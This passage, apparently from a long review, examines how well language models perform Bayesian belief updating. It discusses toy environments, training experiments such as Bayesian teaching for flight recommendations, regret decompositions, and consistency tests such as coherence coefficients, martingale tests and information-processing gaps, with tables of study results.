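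Software built around a model can also do part of the updating. In Twenty Questions, for example, the BED-LLM system gets only the likelihood of each answer from the model and combines the likelihoods itself. Its developers found that this improved results with earlier models. When Filbry and colleagues rebuilt the system around three newer reasoning models, it no longer consistently outperformed asking the model to do everything.

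A toy score therefore describes a model together with its reasoning mode, tools, instructions and way of answering. If a company uses Gemma 4 31B without reasoning to save money, it would learn very little about the system its customers use from a nearly perfect ProteinWorld score achieved with reasoning. The same model's poor score without reasoning would be just as misleading for a company that lets it reason. Developers need to test the configuration they will deploy and retest it when they change it.

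### Scores near the maximum

A matching configuration isn't enough if the test is too easy. Mu and colleagues based their bingo-cage tests of ChatGPT on two sets of experiments with people. In both, people's efficiency, which is their chance of winning divided by the best achievable chance, was more than 96%. In the two sets, GPT-3.5 scored 12% and 22% below people, GPT-4 scored about the same as people, and GPT-4o scored 1% and 3.5% above them. In a smaller test, the reasoning model o1 had an efficiency close to 100%.

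In Grether's design with even priors, someone who ignored the balls and tossed a coin would have an efficiency of about 75%. That leaves about 25 points between guessing and perfection, and the models after GPT-4 differ by only a few points.

The models' written answers are more informative than their scores. GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior altogether. GPT-4 generally used Bayes' rule but made mistakes in the algebra, and GPT-4o mostly got both right. People and GPT-4 had similar scores, but a model that knows the rule and makes algebra mistakes is likely to fail on different problems from a person who relies on intuition.

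Classic psychology questions likewise no longer separate models. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models from four companies ten questions that reveal biases in people's beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. In another task, models forecast a series in which each value partly depended on the one before. The smaller models overestimated this dependence, as people do, while the larger ones estimated it almost correctly.

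These questions worked well for testing models from 2023 and 2024, but they cannot distinguish a model that gets ten out of ten from a better one. Many are also decades old and widely discussed, so a model may have learned the answers from its training text. Invented worlds such as ProteinWorld make this much less likely, though textbooks still teach the method they require.

If every model a buyer is considering scores between 99% and 100%, their ranking depends largely on chance. The scores will then barely correlate with performance in real use, even if the ability to update beliefs matters a great deal there. Researchers who find no correlation among such models can't tell whether the skill is irrelevant or the test no longer measures differences in it.

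A perfect score on the simple protein test shows that a model can calculate a posterior when the prompt describes the whole process. This rules out computation error as a cause of failure on similar problems in the same configuration, but not model error, because the prompt lists every protein.

Harder arithmetic would spread the scores out again, but judging from the hard version of ProteinWorld, the new differences would largely reflect which systems can run code. Researchers could instead leave a protein off the list or report some results twice without saying so, as often happens outside toy environments.

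## Models trained on a toy process and tested elsewhere

A model that scores well in a toy environment may also do well in real use for reasons unrelated to belief updating, such as being larger or newer than the other models. Training experiments avoid this problem by comparing a trained copy of a model with the original. The training must have caused any reliable difference between the two, though it may have taught the copy something other than better updating.

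### Learning one process exactly

The simplest experiments train a network only on a toy process. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) does this with small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, in toy environments called Bayesian wind tunnels. In one, a hidden rule matches each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. The network sees the pairs one at a time and predicts the output for each new input. After five pairs, 15 outputs are left, and the correct probability of each is 1/15. The training set covered 100,000 of the roughly 2.4 × 10^18 possible rules, so memorising those 100,000 would not have helped.

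A network with 2.7 million parameters came within a total variation distance of 0.027 of the exact answer. A similar network came within 0.018 on a task with a hidden state that changed at random from step to step. In a third task, networks saw 16 pairs of symbols and then had to recall the partner of a given symbol. A transformer was always right, while an LSTM, an older type of network, did no better than guessing.

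Agarwal and colleagues also give the theory behind these results. The predictor with the lowest possible average error on the training process applies Bayes' rule with that process's own priors and likelihoods. The theorem doesn't cover other processes. A network trained on separate draws from the two bags would learn that each red ball multiplies the odds by 7/3, and nothing in its training would stop it from doing this when someone reports every draw twice. The test problems in these experiments came from the same kind of process as the training problems. The results show what a transformer can learn, but they don't establish what a deployed model has learned from ordinary text.

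A network may even fail to learn the process that generated its training data if the notation hides the pattern. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) had transformers infer which kind of rule produced the data. The rule was either a shift, which adds the same amount to every number from 0 to 15 and wraps around to 0 after 15, or an arbitrary matching of the numbers. If both kinds are equally likely at first, three pairs that fit the same shift make a shift 99.5% likely. The trained network's uncertainty was off by 0.12 bits on average.

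The error rose to 1.28 bits when the researchers trained a network on symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence, even though each sequence began with a key to their order. A network more than a hundred times larger also failed. Renaming the numbers leaves the probabilities the same, so it makes no difference to a Bayesian, but it can make the problem much harder for a network. Symbols with fixed meanings caused no trouble, and neither did changing symbols when the rule needed no arithmetic, such as one that swaps symbols in pairs.

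### From flights to hotels and shopping

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, started with models already trained on ordinary text and tested transfer directly. In their toy environment, the model is a flight-booking assistant. For each of departure time, duration, number of stops and price, a simulated traveller has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. This gives 625 combinations, or 624 excluding the one with no preferences at all. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller wanted.

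The travellers always choose the flight that suits them best, so the correct posterior is easy to compute. If a traveller picks a slow $100 flight over two faster, more expensive ones, the choice rules out every combination of preferences that would have favoured one of the others. The remaining combinations stay equally likely. A program that reasons this way, the Bayesian Assistant, correctly predicts 58% of choices among new flights after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

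Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to imitate 6,240 conversations, ten for each traveller. One copy of each model learned from an assistant that always recommended the right flight, and another from the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong in the early rounds. The researchers then tested both copies on flights, hotels and online shopping. The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly after five rounds. The last column gives the Bayesian Assistant's score for flights and hotels. For shopping, it gives the score of the same model trained directly on shopping.

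| Task | Model | Original | Taught correct answers | Taught Bayesian guesses | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma | 37 | 61 | 76 | 81 |
| Flights | Llama | 38 | 62 | 75 | 81 |
| Flights | Qwen | 37 | 53 | 68 | 81 |
| Hotels | Gemma | 37 | 53 | 66 | 81 |
| Hotels | Llama | 41 | 56 | 65 | 81 |
| Hotels | Qwen | 36 | 48 | 59 | 81 |
| Shopping | Gemma | 54 | 61 | 73 | 84 |
| Shopping | Llama | 59 | 63 | 70 | 82 |
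| Shopping | Qwen | 43 | 66 | 69 | 81 |

Training on the Bayesian guesses worked better than training on the correct answers in every row. This is probably because a correct recommendation in the first round depends on preferences the model can't know, while a Bayesian guess depends only on the choices it has seen. Both kinds of training also helped when flights had two to eight features, including some that were not in the training conversations.

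Hotels differ from flights mainly in their features, such as distance to downtown and rating. Shopping differs more, with real products that each have a written description, and a simulated shopper might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL. There are too many possible preferences to list, so the researchers could not build a Bayesian Assistant for shopping. Training on Bayesian guesses about flights still produced 48% to 68% of the improvement from training directly on shopping.

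Better updating may not explain all of this improvement. The copies taught correct answers also got better at shopping, and Qwen's improved nearly as much as its copy taught Bayesian guesses. Both kinds of copies had practised conversations in which a customer's feedback matters, and that practice alone may have helped. About two-thirds of the final gain from Bayesian teaching was already present after the first round of shopping. The models might have learned more from that one choice, or they might have become better at this kind of task. Even so, the Bayesian-taught copies improved by 10 to 14 points between the first round and the fifth, compared with 1 to 9 points for the originals.

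The advantage was less consistent with human customers. Language models without special training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option, according to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*. That assumption is wrong for the simulated travellers, who are as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones. But when 500 people chose flights, the original models predicted their choices well from the start and did not improve over the rounds. The Bayesian-taught models improved, but they outperformed the originals in only some model families. Updating helps more in a toy environment where every preference is equally common than it does with customers whose tastes are easy to guess.

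The Bayesian-taught models also predicted people's choices better than the Bayesian Assistant did. People sometimes chose flights that contradicted their stated preferences, and the Assistant permanently rules out a preference after one contradictory choice. It calculates exactly, but from a wrong model of human customers. The language models learned from the Assistant's recommendations without becoming quite as rigid.

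### Inside the flight models

A model can recommend the right flight without having anything like a posterior inside it. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for one in the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, mainly Gemma. They used linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about the traveller from the middle layers of both trained copies, more accurately from the Bayesian-taught one, but recovered almost nothing from the original model.

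To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers partly replaced each model's internal activity with a pattern typical of a particular preference, such as a liking for cheap flights. They checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayesian-taught copy scored 77% on this test. The copy taught correct answers scored 52%, close to chance.

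They also fed the beliefs recovered by the probes into the Assistant's own formula for choosing a flight. For the Bayesian-taught copy, agreement with the Assistant rose only from 84% to 86%, so it was already using the beliefs the probes could find well. For the copy trained on correct answers, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so training had apparently given it some useful beliefs that it did not fully use.

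This is good evidence that Bayesian teaching changed more than the model's style of answering. But Tsvilodub and colleagues don't regard the trained model as a genuine Bayesian decision maker. No single location held the beliefs, and they had to alter activity across eight layers and more than thirty tokens to change the recommendations. They also studied only flights, so nobody knows whether the same internal beliefs produced the gains in shopping.

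A model's stated beliefs can be much less accurate than its choices. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate each traveller's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5, then worked out which flight the ratings implied. Bayesian teaching raised the accuracy of these implied choices from 48% to 72% for Gemma and from 47% to 72% for Llama. Qwen's direct recommendations improved from 37% to 68%, but the accuracy of its implied choices rose only from 34% to 36%, so a test of its stated beliefs alone would have missed almost all of the improvement.

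### Separating beliefs from decisions

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, developed a way to measure the two separately. They start from regret, the extra cost that a decision has on average compared with the best decision under the correct posterior, and divide it into two parts:

total regret = belief loss + optimisation residual

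Belief loss is the regret the model would have if it acted on its stated belief. The optimisation residual is the difference between the average cost of the model's actions and the average cost of the actions its stated belief implied.

Suppose the correct probability of severe hail is 30%, and the loss is 4 for an unnecessary warning and 6 for a missed storm. The average loss is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 with a warning and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 without one, so the best decision is not to warn. With these losses, a warning is worthwhile only if hail is more than 40% likely.

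| Stated probability | Decision | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Warn | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 45% | Don't warn | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 30% | Warn | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the model makes the right decision despite its stated belief, so the residual is negative. A stated probability of 5% would be further from the truth than 45%, but its belief loss would be zero because, like the true probability, it implies no warning. Belief loss measures only errors that would change a decision, so it depends on the costs. Sun and colleagues use nine different cost ratios and divide regret by the largest possible regret in each case. The figures below are percentages of that maximum.

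They first gave models tables of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and asked about a new case. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had zero regret with at most one feature when they could reason before answering. With five features, GPT-5.5's total regret was 2.1% with reasoning and 3.4% without it. Its belief loss was about the same in both modes (1.7% and 1.5%), but its residual was 0.5% with reasoning and 1.9% without. Reasoning therefore mainly helped GPT-5.5 choose the right action, whereas in ProteinWorld it had mainly corrected the models' beliefs.

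Some of the remaining regret arose because the prompt did not say that the outcome depended only on how many features were present, not which ones. A model could reasonably look at past cases that matched the new one exactly. When Sun and colleagues used the frequencies in those cases as the correct answer, average total regret with five features fell by 25%. So even in a toy environment, an error that comes from an unstated part of the process can look like poor calculation.

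### Training beliefs, decisions or both

Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers instead of giving it examples to imitate. They used the tables and two more realistic tasks. In the first, the model forecast severe hail from a short description of the weather. The correct probabilities came from HailFinder, a forecasting model whose builders included Edwards, Winkler and Murphy. In the second, the model judged from a clinical note whether a patient had a respiratory infection. An AI system wrote the notes about simulated patients, whose symptoms came from a known probabilistic model. Both tasks are toy environments in the sense used here, although they look much more like real work than bags of balls do.

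The researchers compared four kinds of training:

- Belief training rewarded accurate probabilities.
- Decision training rewarded good decisions.
- Mixed training used half the examples for each, in separate conversations.
- Sequential training had the model state a probability and then decide in the same conversation. It rewarded accurate probabilities and decisions that fitted them.

They tested each trained model in two ways, asking for the probability and the decision either in separate conversations or one after the other. The table shows the results for hail, in percentage points of the maximum regret. Negative numbers are improvements.

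| Training | Change in belief loss | Change in total regret, separate conversations | Change in total regret, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | −12.5 | −2.4 | −11.1 |
| Decisions | −2.0 | −18.4 | −3.2 |
| Mixed | −13.6 | −15.9 | −12.3 |
| Sequential | −13.6 | −0.8 | −12.2 |

Belief training greatly improved the model's probabilities, but the model made little use of them unless it had just written them down. Decision training produced the best decisions in separate conversations. Most of that benefit disappeared when the model had to state a probability first, presumably because it then followed that probability, which was still poor. Sun and colleagues suggest that decision training may have taught the model a shortcut from the evidence to the action.

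Sequential training improved decisions by 12.2 points in the format used for training and by less than one point in the other format. Mixed training worked well in both. The clinical results were similar, except that sequential training was the best method in the training format (−11.4 points) and still helped somewhat in the other (−4.2). A developer who trains a model to state probabilities before acting could therefore lose much of the benefit by deploying it in software that asks only for actions.

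Llama 3.1 8B gave broadly similar results, with one serious exception. On the hail task, which was the task used for training, both belief training and sequential training improved its stated probabilities but made its decisions worse, even in the same conversation. Total regret rose by 4.2 points with belief training and 3.4 points with sequential training.

The gains carried over to new decisions about the same evidence. Models trained on the tables with four of the cost ratios improved about as much on the other five. In the clinical task, Qwen's decision training also reduced total regret by 12.3 points in separate conversations where the researchers added the option of deferring the decision. But Sun and colleagues trained a separate version of the model for each task and did not test whether training on tables improves hail forecasts or diagnoses. The method's success in three domains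 shows that it is widely applicable, but it doesn't show that a skill learned in one domain carries over to the others.

### Where transfer stopped

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, tested transfer between quite different tasks and found none. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a program that updates its beliefs after each answer and then asks the question expected to be most informative. The three tasks were identifying three hidden logic circuits by testing inputs, recommending a new film after asking a simulated user to compare others, and guessing a word using feedback on each letter.

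After training on all three, the model did much better on new puzzles of the same kinds. It went from solving none of the circuit puzzles to solving 93%, and from an average of 32 word guesses to 3.4. Its recommended film moved from the middle of the user's ranking to about the top tenth. Learning to write out the program's beliefs was especially useful for films. Models that did so found the user's favourite 34.5% of the time, compared with 8.5% for those that copied only the program's questions and recommendations.

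Li and colleagues then trained models on two kinds of puzzle and tested them on the third, using a common format so that unfamiliar instructions would not cause failure. Every model could solve the puzzles it had trained on. On the third kind, none beat the original model by more than chance could explain, and in one of the three combinations training made performance worse. They ran each training condition only once, so small effects are uncertain, but a broadly useful skill should have produced a larger one.

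This result is compatible with the transfer from flights to shopping. Flights, hotels and shopping all require a model to infer someone's fixed preferences from a series of choices, with feedback in the same form. Circuits, films and word games have much less in common beyond the logic of updating. Li and colleagues' models also had to choose their own questions, which may explain part of the failure. Together, the studies suggest that the models learned a procedure for one family of problems, which still works on a new subject if the structure of the problem stays the same.

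The training that transferred also left out much of what makes real evidence difficult. A simulated traveller's choice either rules out a set of preferences or leaves it possible, so the Bayesian Assistant never has to weigh evidence, and receiving the same choice twice would not change its estimates. With balls, test results or news reports, most evidence makes a hypothesis more or less likely without ruling it out, and counting it twice leads to overconfidence. Sun and colleagues trained models on evidence of this kind but did not test them in other domains. These experiments therefore show that learning to eliminate possibilities can help with new products and, to some extent, with human customers, but not that a model taught to weigh noisy evidence properly in one domain will do so in another.

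## Consistency tests where no correct posterior is known

Nobody can write down the process that generates a company's finances or a patient's symptoms. Researchers can still prompt a model for its prior and likelihoods, apply Bayes' rule to them, and compare the result with the posterior the model outputs. Filbry and colleagues used this kind of test for Twenty Questions. Such tests work on almost any realistic question, but they measure only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another.

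### Favourite authors

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, read beliefs from the probabilities a model gives to its next words. In one example, the model continues a text in which someone is about to name a favourite author. The researchers record the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare", add a sentence in which the speaker says they prefer social observers, and record them again. They then reverse the order and measure how likely that sentence is after each author's name. With c₁ and c₂ for the two authors and x for the added sentence, this gives two quantities:

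expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

For a perfect Bayesian, the two are always equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them, calculated here across 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and earlier conversation in ten categories. The table shows the smallest model in the researchers' summary and the largest from each of the four other families.

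| Model | Coherence coefficient | Slope of observed on expected updates | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models were more coherent, with a correlation of 0.91 between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size. But the coefficient is itself a correlation, so it doesn't measure how far beliefs move. A model whose beliefs always moved half as far as its own likelihoods implied would have a coefficient of 1 and a slope of 0.5, so researchers need to report both the coefficient and the slope.

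The slopes look like the underinference that Edwards found in people, whose weights on evidence were 0.2 to 0.5, but they may have other causes. Imran and colleagues found lower slopes when the added sentence was less probable, and they suspect that the rarity of their evidence sentences caused the low values. The probability of an exact sentence also depends on both its wording and its meaning, and random error in the expected updates would flatten the slope even if the model updated perfectly.

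Other researchers ask models for the numbers directly. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, compares each stated posterior with the one implied by the model's other estimates. Those estimates can contradict each other. If a model assigns a 60% chance to a hypothesis, an 80% chance to the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and only a 40% chance to the evidence overall, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 120%. *BASIL* caps such results at 100%, which makes the contradiction look smaller than it is. In the hospital problem about a doctor and a nurse, Vitali and Banaji found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually stated lower posteriors than their own numbers implied, though the gap was smaller than it was for many people.

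### A coherent model that is badly wrong

Suppose a bank asks a model how likely a company is to default on its debt this year. The model gives 10%, which is correct for companies of this kind. Then the finance director resigns. The model estimates that this happens at 45% of companies that are about to default and 5% of others, so it multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 9 and gives a new probability of 50%. Its prior, likelihoods and posterior are consistent under Bayes' rule.

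In fact, finance directors resign at 6% of companies that are about to default and 5% of others, so the resignation is very weak evidence and the correct answer is 12%. Comparing the model's own numbers with each other can't reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the 45%. The model would make the same mistake about every company whose finance director resigned, and its coherence coefficient would still be 1.

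### Drifting answers

Martingale tests don't require anyone to ask for a likelihood. A Bayesian can't predict the direction of their next change of belief, and this also applies when the new "evidence" is a guess of their own. If θₙ is the set of probabilities a model gives to its next answer after it has already answered n times, then for any number of further answers k:

expected value of θₙ₊ₖ, given the first n answers = θₙ

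If a model is Bayesian, its tenth answer to a question should have the same distribution as its first, averaged over many runs. Falck and colleagues applied this test to language models in 2024, using artificial tasks such as continuing random sequences. The models failed, and the researchers concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same commonsense question repeatedly, with its earlier answers still in its context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five answers from separate conversations into the prompt removed most of the drift. Further training also reduced the drift, without making the model less accurate. The researchers note that a stable average is necessary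 but not sufficient for the martingale property.

A model that fails the test may still predict well. A Bayesian who regards the items as interchangeable would ignore their order, but transformers track each item's position. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) argues that this is partly why transformers violate the martingale property, and that they still come close to the best possible predictions.

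Passing is also weak evidence that a model updates correctly. A model could give answer A a 60% chance, guess once, and then become certain of its guess. In 60% of runs it would guess A and its belief in A would rise to 100%, and in the other 40% that belief would fall to zero. The average would still be 60%, so the model would pass even though its only basis for certainty was its own guess.

Real evidence makes the test more demanding because it can reveal errors that news made up by the model cannot. The bank's model predicts that 9% of finance directors will resign. It would raise its default forecast to 50% for their companies and lower it to 6% for the rest, so the average would stay at 10%, as it should. In reality only 5.1% resign, so across many companies the average forecast would fall from 10% to 8.3%. A researcher could tell from this fall that something was wrong without waiting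 to see which companies defaulted.

### When breaking Bayes' rule helps

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for models to take evidence into account. For example, a developer can put the evidence in the prompt and ask for a new belief, or ask the model for the prior and likelihoods and have software multiply them. They treated each method as a rule that turns input information into output information, and measured how far it departs from Bayes' rule, which they call the information processing gap.

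The idea goes back to the economist Arnold Zellner, who showed in 1988 that Bayes' rule is the only rule whose output contains exactly as much information as its input, when information is measured in a particular way. If q is the model's stated probability for a hypothesis and b is the probability that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods, Zellner's measure of the difference is:

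gap = sum over all hypotheses of q × log(q/b)

This gap is a KL divergence, like the score in ProteinWorld, but it compares the model's posterior with the one implied by the model's own numbers instead of the correct one. A gap of zero means the two match exactly. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) cautions that comparisons between rules depend on Zellner's choice of measure, so a different measure could reverse the ranking of two imperfect methods.

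Chen and colleagues found that some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, but that under other methods the models seemed to follow shortcuts learned in training. These shortcuts often led to better performance on the final task than exact Bayesian updates did.

The bank's model shows how this can happen. The table compares three answers after a resignation, with the gap calculated using natural logarithms. The last column gives the average Brier score (lower is better) across companies whose finance director resigned.

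| Answer | Information processing gap | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, from the model's own likelihoods | 0 | 0.25 |
| 30%, from a cautious shortcut | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 12%, the correct answer | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The gap is smallest for the least accurate answer and largest for the correct one. Training the model to close the gap without correcting its likelihoods would move its answer from 30% to 50% and make its forecasts worse.

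Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world are misspecified. If a prior and a set of likelihoods are correct, no other way of combining them can lead to better decisions on average than acting on the Bayesian posterior. So if a shortcut reliably does better, the prior or at least one of the likelihoods must be wrong. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related result, that extra information can't hurt a Bayesian who correctly understands its source. It defines misspecification loss as the accuracy a model loses by relying on a source that makes its answers worse. This loss can come from a wrong prior, wrong likelihoods, or combining them incorrectly, but exact updates rule out the last of these.

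The inputs can be wrong because the model misjudges how strong a piece of evidence is, leaves out a hypothesis, or treats two reports of the same fact as independent. The model may also have information that it can't express as a number when asked for a likelihood, in which case the elicitation is partly at fault. In a similar result from half a century ago, weather forecasters' direct judgments scored better than a formal combination of their own likelihood ratios.

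This finding matters for toy environments because they usually supply the correct inputs. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, the prompt contains the true prior and the true distribution of every attribute, so any departure from Bayes' rule makes the beliefs less accurate. The same departure may be useful caution when a model has to supply the likelihoods itself. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* argues similarly that, on unfamiliar prompts, a Bayesian who relies on the training distribution has the wrong model and will generally not do best. A buyer who picked the model with the smallest departures in a toy environment could therefore end up with worse forecasts. How often this would happen depends on how wrong the models' likelihoods are, which the gap doesn't measure.

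### Coherence over a long game

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used the coherence coefficient to follow beliefs over time. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played a repeated two-choice game, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to find the one person who doesn't know a secret word. The researchers asked the models for their beliefs and also used linear probes to estimate beliefs from the models' internal activity. The probe estimates were more accurate than the stated beliefs in four of five tasks.

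To calculate the expected updates, Sobotka and colleagues used likelihoods from the game instead of the model's own. In the repeated game, for example, they knew how often each type of opponent chose each action. This makes the test closer to a toy environment than the test with authors is.

Internal beliefs were fairly coherent at first, but their coefficient fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the repeated game and by the third turn of the other two. In the repeated game, Llama's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. People in the bag experiments also underinferred more as the number of draws grew. A developer who tested only the first few rounds would have missed this decline.

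### Choosing chemistry experiments

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models a task closer to real research. The models chose batches of experiments to find the best protein, catalyst or set of reaction conditions, and received results from seven published datasets. A separate AI system read the models' reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient was to belong to the best candidate. The researchers also inferred the models' beliefs from the experiments they chose, and these beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with those estimated from the reasoning.

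They applied Augenblick and Rabin's test of excess movement and a second measure, the martingale score, which is the slope from regressing changes in belief on prior beliefs. A Bayesian scores zero on both. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, a sign of overreaction to new data.

Errors in measuring beliefs can produce the same pattern. If a model stays at 50% but the AI judge reads its belief as 60% in one round and 50% in the next, the record shows a high belief that fell back. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found overreaction at every step. The overreaction was similar whether the prompt gave the full chemistry, replaced the names with generic labels, or removed the chemistry. Beliefs moved most after the first results, and later updates were closer to the right size, which is the reverse of what happened in the repeated game.

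The overreaction matches experiments with cards, in which people and language models both overreacted to weak evidence. But He and colleagues, who introduced the martingale score in 2025, found the opposite error when models reasoned repeatedly about future events or academic papers. Those models became more entrenched in their original views. Measurement error can't explain this, because it would make beliefs look less entrenched. The more likely reason is that the models received no new data and had only their own reasoning to respond to. The same models might overreact to an experiment's results and still become entrenched when they reason without new data, so a card test could predict the first error but not the second.

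None of the set-ups clearly beat the average statistical method across the seven datasets, but overreaction may not be the main reason. The models kept choosing experiments that resembled those already in the prompt, even when they wrote in their reasoning that they intended to explore. Removing the history from the prompt restored exploration.

### Counting the prior once or twice

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, built a system that searches datasets for surprising hypotheses. To measure surprise, it asks GPT-4o several times whether a hypothesis is true, shows it the results of a statistical analysis, and asks again. The proportion of "true" answers serves as the belief. If the model gives k₁ "true" answers out of n before the evidence and k₂ out of n afterwards, the system calculates the new belief as:

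(1 + k₁ + k₂) / (2 + 2n)

With nine "true" answers out of ten before the evidence and two out of ten afterwards, pooling all twenty answers gives an estimate of 12/22, or 55%. This includes an adjustment for small samples, which adds one to the number of "true" answers and two to the total. With the same adjustment, the later answers alone would give 3/12, or 25%.

The difference matters because the system normally counts a result as surprising only if the belief crosses 50%. The first answers put the belief at 83%, so a fall to 25% would count as surprising, but a fall to 55% would not.

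Either figure could be wrong. The formula assumes that the later answers reflect only the evidence. If GPT-4o had already taken its prior into account in those answers, adding the earlier ones would count the prior twice. The formula also gives both sets of answers equal weight because the system asked the same number of questions each time, regardless of how strong the evidence was. But the later answers alone would also be misleading if the evidence in the prompt had led the model to neglect its prior. Telling which figure was more accurate would require independent facts about the hypotheses.

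### Whether stated beliefs predict decisions

These tests would be of little use if the beliefs researchers measure had no connection with what models do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this connection by asking nine models for 16 different responses to each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three of the responses were probability judgments, and the other 13 were decisions, such as whether to test a patient.

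The researchers assumed that a single hidden number, z, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. The chance of choosing an action rises with z:

log odds of acting = α + β × log odds of z

Here α and β describe how the model responds to a particular question. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, a single stated probability recovered more than 90% of the predictive performance above chance.

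The wording of a decision also mattered less for stronger models. If a missed case costs four times as much as a false alarm, or a bet wins four points or loses one, acting is worthwhile above a probability of 20%. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was worded as a bet. The strongest models hardly showed this difference.

This is good evidence that asking a capable model for a probability is worthwhile, but it doesn't establish that the stated number causes the decision, since both could come from something else. Sobotka and colleagues tested causation more directly by altering the internal activity that represented a belief. In the repeated game, this moved the models' choices towards the expected ones in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, and the effect was weaker elsewhere. The models would have earned more in about 95% of the repeated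 games if they had chosen the best action for their own internal beliefs. But they had to answer with a single letter, and reasoning might have helped them use what they had inferred.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because a decision can be predictable from a belief without being the best one for that belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that decisions contained information about the outcome that stated beliefs left out, though not much for the strongest models. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that models had limited ability to say which features of a choice had influenced them.

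Smolin and Wilder's cases didn't unfold over time, so their results concern beliefs at one moment, not updating. How far a probability should move on new evidence depends on how much evidence is already behind it, which the probability alone doesn't show. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) investigates this in language models. Suppose two observers start with no idea how biased a coin is. After k heads in n flips, each should give the next flip a (k + 1)/(n + 2) chance of heads. One has seen two heads in two flips and the other 74 heads in 98, so both say 75%. If the next four flips are tails, the first should drop to 37.5% and the second only to 72%.

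Beliefs can also change with no new evidence. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for several probabilities each time. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences in the reasoning. A researcher who takes the prior from one conversation and the posterior from another may therefore mistake this variation for a response to the evidence.

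### What only outcomes can add

Consistency tests can replace the known answer when the aim is to find contradictions. They can show that an agent's updates shrink over a long task, or that its beliefs keep returning to where they were, even when nobody could calculate a correct posterior. But they can't show whether the agent's likelihoods are right or reliably reveal a missing hypothesis. Imran and colleagues compare options in pairs because nobody could list every possible author, so a model could pass their test without leaving any probability for authors it hadn't considered.

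Researchers can learn more from a consistency test if they use questions whose outcomes will become known, because they can then score both the model's stated posterior and the one that Bayes' rule gives from its own prior and likelihoods. If the calculated posterior is more accurate, the model has useful information but combines it badly, and training on toy problems or using software for the arithmetic might help. If the stated posterior is more accurate, as often happened with Chen and colleagues' shortcuts, correcting the arithmetic would make the forecasts worse, and the developer should improve the model's knowledge of the subject instead.

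## The same models in simulated worlds and real forecasting

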